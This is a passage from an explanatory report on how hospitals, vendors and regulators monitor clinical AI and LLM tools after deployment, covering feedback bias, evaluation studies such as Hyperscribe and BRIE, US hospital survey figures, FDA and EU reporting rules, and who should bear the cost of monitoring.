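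Users rejected 39% of the rated answers in the test period, so a program that always predicted acceptance would have been right 61% of the time. The model did modestly better, at 65%, using the threshold the researchers chose for overall accuracy. They suggest using the predictions to trigger extra checks or to stop the LLM from answering, but they only estimated the benefit. Users may also reject a correct answer because it is too long or badly organised.

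The ratings came from an unrepresentative group of users. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, used the LLM often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often. Primary care departments and inpatient wards also gave more feedback than others. The researchers left the effects of this for later work, but they could be large. Suppose residents and nurses each receive 10,000 answers of equal quality, and residents seldom bother to praise a good one (invented figures):

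| | Residents | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad answers with a thumbs-down | 50 | 50 |
| Good answers | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Good answers with a thumbs-up | 50 | 450 |
| Negative share of ratings | 50% | 10% |

The LLM appears to be five times worse for residents, although both groups got equally good answers. Giving residents' ratings more weight would not help, because those ratings contain too many complaints. The same problem affects the prediction model. Knowing a user's department may improve its predictions partly because some departments are quicker to complain, not because they get worse answers.

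Comparisons between patient groups could go wrong in the same way. If residents treat most of a hospital's uninsured patients, answers about those patients will seem worse than they are. If residents stop giving feedback, serious errors about the same patients may never appear in the data. To compare groups fairly, the hospital needs experts to review a random sample of answers, including those that nobody rated.

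### Feedback after the pilot in Brussels

Feedback also tends to fade once a tool becomes routine. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, added an assistant based on the open model Qwen3-235B to its record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot in which 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant. The hospital then offered it to all its clinicians, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months.

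Total feedback fell after the pilot, even though there were far more users. The researchers suggest that people report less once they use a system routinely, and they recommend adding automated monitoring. The pilot also probably attracted enthusiasts, which may help explain the drop. Its physicians averaged about 17 conversations in a month, compared with roughly three a month for later users. A hospital that plans its monitoring around pilot feedback is likely to get much less than it expects.

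Other reporting systems have a similar weakness. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing patient safety monitoring has difficulty detecting AI risks. This monitoring traditionally relies on clinicians, patients and families to notice that something has gone wrong.

The Brussels hospital paid $400,000 for the server that runs the assistant, though it also uses the server for research and clinical coding. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on hardware costing less than $50,000. Running the model in-house makes monitoring easier because an outside company can't change it without the hospital's knowledge. But the study measured adoption and deliberately left out clinical outcomes and time savings. Steady use is weak evidence of quality, since clinicians can keep using an assistant whose errors they don't notice.

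### Seven versions of Hyperscribe

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Hyperscribe, an ambient scribe that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, led the evaluation. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them real consultations. The company used these criteria to test seven versions of the software before deciding which changes to deploy. Each version wrote ten notes per case. The table shows the median score and the lower quartile, the score below which a quarter of the notes fell.

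| Main change | Median | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| None (original version) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Detection of instructions by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median score rose by about 11 points, almost entirely when the company switched to newer language models. Three earlier rounds of engineering had barely changed it. The scores are therefore weak evidence that monitoring improved the notes, but the tests did show that the company could cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30%, without lowering the scores, by using cheaper models for simple steps.

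Live feedback led to more specific repairs. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The engineers found that the prompt gave vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote it and changed the speech recognition provider, and complaints of this kind fell. Such an error could affect a patient's care for years but would be easy to miss in an average score.

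Over three months, the share of feedback entries reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The trend is encouraging but uncertain, because there were only 107 entries. Some dissatisfied users may also have stopped giving feedback, as the Brussels experience suggests can happen.

The tests required $25,334 of computing and 919 hours of clinicians' time. At the roughly $100 an hour implied by the paper's cost per set of criteria, that time was worth about $92,000, more than three times the cost of the computing. Testing another version on the same cases costs about $3,600. Unlike a single hospital, a vendor can spread the initial expense over all its customers.

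### A test that renews itself

A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time because clinicians change how they write notes and a new model may have been trained on the answers. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a test that a hospital can regenerate from its current records.

The software starts with newly admitted hospital patients. One LLM step extracts facts from all their earlier notes. A second step uses these facts and the doctor's admission note, which indicates what mattered at the time, to write questions and answers. The answers must be based on the earlier notes, so a model can't pass the test by copying the admission note.

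The researchers generated 675 questions from the records of 68 Stanford patients, and two physicians reviewed each one. The physicians judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 92% of the answers consistent with the record. After the researchers removed questions with unresolved problems, 508 remained.

They then tested nine models, using several ways of searching the records. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. Invented facts were rare. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. A hospital that counts only unsupported claims, as Stanford did for its chat summaries, could therefore miss omissions, the most common problem. Some omissions may be harmless, because doctors differ on what a good answer should include. The models did better when the researchers allowed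 several reference answers.

The researchers also regenerated the whole test without clinicians, using admissions from two years later, and it was about as difficult as before. This is promising, but a test can stay difficult partly because some of its questions are bad. If the new questions are like the original ones, about one in six is not clinically relevant, so physicians should check a sample after each renewal. The hospital should also run the old and new questions on the same model to tell a change in the test from a change in the model.

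Renewal greatly reduces the need for expert time. The paper's figures imply that each run still costs about $970 if Claude Opus 4.7 is given the full records, or about $140 if the software first selects the 50 most relevant documents. That is cheap enough to repeat the test whenever a model changes. Although BRIE is a monitoring tool, the study does not show that a hospital used it to catch a fault in a live system.

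### Comparing groups of patients

None of these results compares groups of patients. Shah, Ambers and colleagues write that Stanford's ethics reviews recommend monitoring performance across patient groups, but they give no figures. The University of California, San Francisco, made equity one of its priorities when it chose measures for its ambient scribes. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, a panel rated each possible measure from 1 to 9 and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. UCSF has not posted results there. A feasibility rule is sensible for a first set of measures, but it could exclude comparisons between patient groups if the data are hard to collect.

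Breaking down clinicians' agreement by patient group would not settle the matter, because agreement stays high when the clinicians share the LLM's bias.

The data are also often too sparse to compare groups of patients. Stanford's physicians rated roughly 594 cases that the surgical tool had not flagged and found 19 patients (3.2%) whom it had apparently missed. A group that made up 10% of patients would account for about two of the 19, far too few to compare with other groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the tool missed patients in one group twice as often as in another, the hospital would need to review about 700 unflagged cases from each group. At ten minutes per case, that would take more than 230 hours.

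## How common auditing and monitoring are, and what rules require

Few hospitals have Stanford's staff or money, so its programme is a poor guide to what most hospitals do. The best US figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology. The survey's questions about checking AI cover predictive tools, such as risk scores, but not LLMs.

### What US hospitals report

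Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 65% of hospitals in the 2023 survey used predictive models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them for bias.

The 44% probably leaves out hospitals that checked only a few of their models. The table shows the 2023 and 2024 survey results in more detail for hospitals that used predictive AI.

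| What the hospital had done | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored some or a few after launch | not asked | 20% |

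The share of hospitals that did any bias checks hardly changed, but those that did them covered more of their models. These figures may overstate how much checking hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and those that take AI governance seriously may have been more willing to reply. The person who answered was usually the chief information officer, who may not know what each department does. On bias, 21% chose "don't know", and only about 5% said they checked none of their models. The answers also don't show how thorough the checks were. A hospital could answer yes whether it compared error rates across five patient groups or looked at a single average for men and women.

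Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to check models locally if they had built the models themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In a summary by the University of Minnesota, Nong warns that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. The hospitals that would benefit most from a local check are the least likely to do one. They are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

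LLMs were already common when these surveys took place. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI inside their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A smaller share of hospitals probably check their LLM tools for bias than check their predictive models, because free text is harder to check than a risk score.

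### Surveillance plans and continued oversight

Makers rarely publish plans for monitoring their products after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-deployment surveillance plan. Some makers may monitor their products without publishing a plan, so this figure is better evidence of how many publish plans than of how many monitor their products. Unpublished plans are still little help to a hospital choosing between products.

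Other reviews of FDA documents found similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024. Only 16.7% reported a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker release updates agreed in advance with the FDA without a new application. Only 15.5% of the public summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that a large proportion of the summaries for devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 lacked information about bias assessment.

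Evidence of how AI devices affect patients' health is even rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

Hospitals publish little about how they oversee AI tools after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, but does not name the review, so readers can't easily check it. Clinicians had helped to develop and test nearly all of the tools, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing them. Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears as soon as the software goes live is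 too strong, because a paper about building a tool may leave out what the hospital did later. Even if the papers were complete and the 12 deployments were a random sample, as many as a quarter of all deployments could still have such a mechanism.

### Why fault reports rarely reveal bias

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Makers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions.

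In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 of this system's reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because their makers may just be more careful about reporting.

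The reports were often incomplete or misleading. None gave the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. Two reports recorded a death, but there was no sign that the device had contributed to either. Software for heart scans appeared to have missed a patient's heart disease, and the maker reported an injury, then investigated and found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Serious faults can also produce very few reports. A remote monitoring system had only two, both about emergency alerts that never reached the staff who needed them.

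Bias is especially hard to find this way, because each report describes one event and bias is a pattern across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a healthy patient. Nobody can tell from that one patient whether the device malfunctioned, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong.

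Even with perfect reporting, the FDA could not compare error rates between groups without knowing how many patients in each group the device had assessed. Suppose a triage adviser misses 10 of 100 emergencies among Spanish-speaking patients and 20 of 400 among English-speaking patients (invented figures). If staff reported every miss, the FDA would receive twice as many reports about English speakers, although the miss rate is twice as high for Spanish speakers (10% against 5%). In practice, staff would overlook some misses, and probably nobody would file a malfunction report because a system wrote worse summaries for one group of patients.

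Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that these reports also give little warning of other problems. They followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices. Makers had recalled 43 devices, including 22 of those 826. The search relied on matching product names and may have missed some reports, but a hospital can't treat an empty record as evidence of safety.

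Ren and colleagues also found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. This difference is weak evidence that testing before release prevents recalls, because the devices differed in many other ways. For example, products that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. About three-quarters of the 903 devices were for radiology, so neither this study nor the one by Babic and colleagues is a good guide to how often LLMs fail.

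A voluntary system now covers some of what MAUDE leaves out. ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates hazards in medical technology, has extended its problem reporting network to any AI tool used in patient care, including tools that are not medical devices. It sends its findings to whoever reported the problem. ECRI also surveyed 124 managers responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected care. The survey measures how many managers knew of an error, so it can't show how often the tools make one.

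### US device rules and the tools outside them

The duties the FDA imposes apply only to medical devices, and most take effect after a known event. The agency can order a follow-up study of a particular product, but no general rule requires the maker of a cleared AI device to keep measuring its accuracy or to compare its errors across patient groups.

Many LLM tools fall outside even these duties. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for administration and, under certain conditions, for keeping patient records. It also removed software that gives recommendations to a health professional, as long as the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In practice, the main uses of LLMs fall roughly as follows:

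| Tool | Likely position under FDA rules |
|---|---|
| Ambient scribe that only drafts notes | Usually outside |
| Tool that drafts replies to patients | Usually outside if it handles routine messages; less clear if it gives medical advice |
| Adviser that suggests diagnoses to a doctor | Outside if the doctor can review the reasons and need not rely on the tool |
| Software that a company sells to patients for diagnosis | A device |
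| General chatbot that people ask about symptoms | Depends on what the company says the product is for |

The condition about independent review is harder to apply to an LLM than to a simple risk formula. A doctor can check a formula's inputs and weights, but an LLM can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer, and a busy doctor may not check those reasons against the patient's record. Some tools that are legally outside the rules may therefore influence care as much as some regulated ones.

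Consumer products have a similar gap, because makers of wellness gadgets aren't required to report faults. Scott Lucas of ECRI warns that users often can't tell a validated medical device from a wellness gadget that estimates blood oxygen, according to HIT Consultant.

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices based on generative AI. In 2026 it published a discussion paper on them and asked for comments. AI is also among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking but, unlike a regulation, does not bind companies.

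### Discrimination, transparency and voluntary standards

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all US hospitals. Under a 2024 federal rule, the ban explicitly covers tools that support decisions about patient care, whether or not the FDA considers them devices. From May 1, 2025, the rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

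This rule is the closest thing in US law to a duty to audit for bias, but it does not prescribe a test, a sample size or an acceptable difference between groups, so a hospital could meet it with very little measurement. The duty to search for tools also depends on whether they use inputs such as race, age or sex. The risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited did not use race, so a hospital looking only for tools that did would have missed one of the best-documented cases of racial bias. LLMs are easier to identify because clinical notes nearly always mention the patient's age and sex.

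A second federal rule, on transparency, required developers of certified record systems to supply information about their predictive tools in a form that Babic and colleagues compare to a nutrition label. A hospital in rural California could learn from such a label that the developer tested the tool only on middle-aged men in New York, but not whether the tool still works.

The government later proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would cut these requirements back. It would remove more than half of the certification criteria for record systems, including requirements on decision support, according to a summary by ECRI, which sent the government its comments in February 2026. Without the federal requirement, hospitals would have to get the same information through their contracts with vendors. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample contract clauses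 and a checklist for auditing a product before buying it, partly because federal requirements are narrowing. Hospitals should check the current text of both rules before relying on either.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). Hospitals can keep their ordinary accreditation without it. The certification standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, safety monitoring, and transparency and training. They follow guidance from 2025 and match the advice of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Certification may have some effect if insurers or large buyers begin to ask for it, but there is no evidence yet that certified hospitals find more faults or treat patients more equally.

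### Europe and the UK

European law makes manufacturers responsible for more of the monitoring. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system throughout a product's life, following a written plan. The manufacturer must generally report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies or the public is at risk. It must also publish a safety notice when it corrects a dangerous fault in products already in use.

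European rules require makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks, which is closer to statistical monitoring than anything in the FDA's reporting rules. Regulators can therefore act on a pattern even when no single event was severe. The duty still relies on someone noticing and recording each incident. It also doesn't specifically require makers to compare groups of patients, and a tool that had always worked worse for one group would show no increase in incidents.

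The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body. Makers will have to examine their data for bias and monitor performance after release. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, watch how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act, adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the duties have not taken effect, and makers of these devices must follow the Medical Device Regulation.

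In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces similar surveillance rules for device makers, which became stricter on June 16, 2025. British authorities count more kinds of LLM tools as medical devices than the FDA does. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, a tool that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation is likely to be one. A scribe's maker could therefore have a legal duty to monitor it in Britain but not in the United States.

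### The FDA's project with ECRI

The US government is now trying to collect the performance data that fault reports lack. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference on November 18. The aim is to measure devices over time where clinicians use them, and ECRI was looking for hospitals to help design the method. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

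*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish the results in reports and interactive dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so useful results are unlikely before 2028. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes tools its researchers are developing to detect changes in a device's inputs and find the causes of a decline in its performance.

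The project could provide the number of patients a device has assessed, the missing denominator needed to calculate real error rates. It could reveal bias only if hospitals also supply the patients' characteristics and reliable labels. The hospitals that volunteer may be large and well staffed, and their results would then be a poor guide to rural hospitals. The contract covers medical devices, so it would exclude most tools that draft notes and summaries unless ECRI and the FDA widen it.

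### Who should do the work

Part of the disagreement about monitoring is over who should pay for it. The argument for having makers pay is that one company can test a new version once for all its customers and knows when the version changes. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report any changes in the training data or conditions of use to the FDA every quarter. They also want makers to check whether similar patients get similar results and to compare performance across demographic groups. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, likewise asked the FDA to hold manufacturers accountable for generative AI devices (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

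But makers see little of what happens on the ward. Babic and colleagues accept that a hospital's patients can change without the maker's knowledge. A maker also stands to gain from good results, and even an honest maker can choose an unsuitable label, as Epic did with its first sepsis model.

Hospitals have the patient records and can see how staff use a tool. Runquist argues that the leaders who decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor have the most direct influence over whether AI widens disparities. Schabacker says someone must have the authority to override a device, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to use again. A manufacturer or a national registry can't do this in the middle of the night. Schabacker also doubts that a clinician's brief look at an AI result protects patients, and wants hospitals to audit whether such reviews catch serious errors.

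The objection is cost, which falls hardest on small hospitals. If every hospital had to do what Stanford does, many would probably give up useful tools or fill in forms without measuring anything. Nong and colleagues prefer policies that connect poorer hospitals with organisations that can evaluate AI for them. Runquist proposes lighter duties for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Hospitals that build their own models face a different problem, because they have no outside developer to share the work. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves.

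A shared registry could combine data from hospitals that are too small to learn much from their own. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes building on the association's network of hospitals, which already send it data to improve the quality of care. It recommends more monitoring for riskier tools, so a triage adviser would get more attention than a scheduling tool. However, pooled figures can hide a fault at one hospital, and a registry is slow to start because hospitals first have to agree on definitions and send in comparable data.

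These proposals are largely compatible, because each party can see something the others can't. Makers are best placed to test and announce every new version, and a registry is best placed to compare small groups of patients. That leaves the hospital with a modest share of the work. For example, a rural hospital might review 50 AI-written summaries each quarter, which takes about eight hours at ten minutes each, and normally find serious errors in 10% of them. If it investigates whenever it finds ten or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. If the error rate rises to 30%, it will have about a 96% chance of noticing each quarter. This check is far too small to detect bias against a minority of the hospital's patients, but it would catch a broken data feed or a disastrous update within a few months.
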